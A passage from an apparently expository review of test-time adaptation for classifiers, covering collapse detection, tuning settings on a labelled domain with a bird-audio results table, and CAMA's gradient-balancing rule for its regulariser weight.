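Feature similarity may be another candidate for detecting collapse. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent made features more alike on the corruptions where it collapsed and less alike on the others. But Kang and Guo grouped the corruptions after seeing the outcomes, so they didn't test whether similarity could detect collapse. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the average cosine similarity rose only from 0.91 to 0.92 during collapse, which would be easy to miss.

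### Choosing settings on another domain

One way to choose a regulariser's weight, which most of them have, is to tune it on a similar domain that has labels. In the bird-recording study, Boudiaf and colleagues used labels from one site to choose each method's learning rate, the parameters to update and any method-specific weights. The table shows mean average precision in the main experiment, where clips could have several labels. The first row is the tuning site.

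| Site | No adaptation | Pseudo-labels | SHOT | NOTELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Sierras (tuning) | 63.8% | 72.0% | 67.5% | 78.1% |
| Sierra Nevada | 56.2% | 62.8% | 57.8% | 66.0% |
| Powdermill | 50.9% | 57.8% | 53.7% | 62.0% |
| Hawai'i | 51.8% | 28.0% | 57.7% | 65.5% |
| Caples | 48.7% | 54.0% | 52.1% | 58.5% |
| Sapsucker Woods | 53.0% | 38.6% | 43.9% | 67.1% |
| Colombia | 46.6% | 47.6% | 46.6% | 50.6% |

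Pseudo-labelling gained 8.2 points at the tuning site and helped at four of the six others, but it lost 23.8 points in Hawai'i and 14.4 at Sapsucker Woods. Nothing at the tuning site indicated where it would fail. NOTELA, which combines noisy training with labels from neighbouring recordings, improved on the source model at every site with the same settings. For a user without labels, that consistency may matter more than the best result on one domain.

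The number of training steps is also a setting to tune. As with Dropout Student, a good result can depend on stopping in time, which isn't feasible without labels. A diversity weight that looks right after 100 steps may be too weak after 10,000.

### Balancing the gradients

CAMA sets the weight λ of its prior term from the unlabelled stream itself. Before adapting, Kang and Guo compute the gradients of the entropy term and the prior term on the first few batches and take the ratio of their lengths:

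λ₀ = Σ ‖gradient of the mean entropy‖ / Σ ‖gradient of KL(p̄‖π)‖

The sums run over the calibration batches. This weight gives the two terms equal influence. CAMA then applies its correction for small batches, which moves the weight towards 1, and keeps the final weight at or above 1.

Calling the two gradients g and k, Kang and Guo show why this is a sensible choice when they conflict. One small step lowers both terms only if

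|g·k| / ‖k‖² < λ < ‖g‖² / |g·k|

and λ₀ is the geometric mean of the two limits. Suppose g has length 3, k has length 1 and the angle between them is 120 degrees. Their product is then −1.5, so any weight between 1.5 and 6 works, and λ₀ is 3. The range narrows as the gradients become more opposed, and it disappears when they point in exactly opposite directions.

That happens in the earlier examples, where a shared bias b is the only trainable parameter. For the four inputs, the entropy push is 0.082 and the diversity push is 0.094 in the other direction, so λ₀ is 0.87. CAMA would therefore use the minimum weight of 1, which was enough to prevent the collapse. For the ten inputs with a 90/10 split, λ₀ against an even target is 0.99, so the weight is again 1, and the wrong target did no harm at that weight. In these simple cases, the rule limits the damage from a wrong target because it largely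 cancels the initial push, but this would also leave a real bias mostly uncorrected.

Kang and Guo tested fixed weights on CIFAR-10-C and used the true labels to find the best one for each corruption. CAMA's automatic weight gave accuracy within 1% of that achieved with the best fixed weights.

The exact weight seems to matter little once it is large enough. Calibrating on fog gave a weight of 5.07 and on Gaussian noise 1.58, but using a weight and reference from the wrong family of corruptions changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points. A constant weight of around 4 might therefore have done nearly as well on this benchmark. The rule's main advantage is that no one has to find that constant, which could differ for another model or dataset.

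Calibration takes about 20% of CAMA's running time on the CIFAR benchmarks. It also does not tune other settings, including the learning rate and the batch size, which Kang and Guo took from an earlier method. On ImageNet-C, reducing the batch from 200 images to 16 raised accuracy from 31.8% to 36.6%, mainly because the model was updated 313 times instead of 25.

Lim and colleagues tune more settings automatically, adjusting them during the run according to how far the new data seem to be from the old. Like CAMA's rule, this needs no target labels, but it depends on measuring that distance reliably without them.
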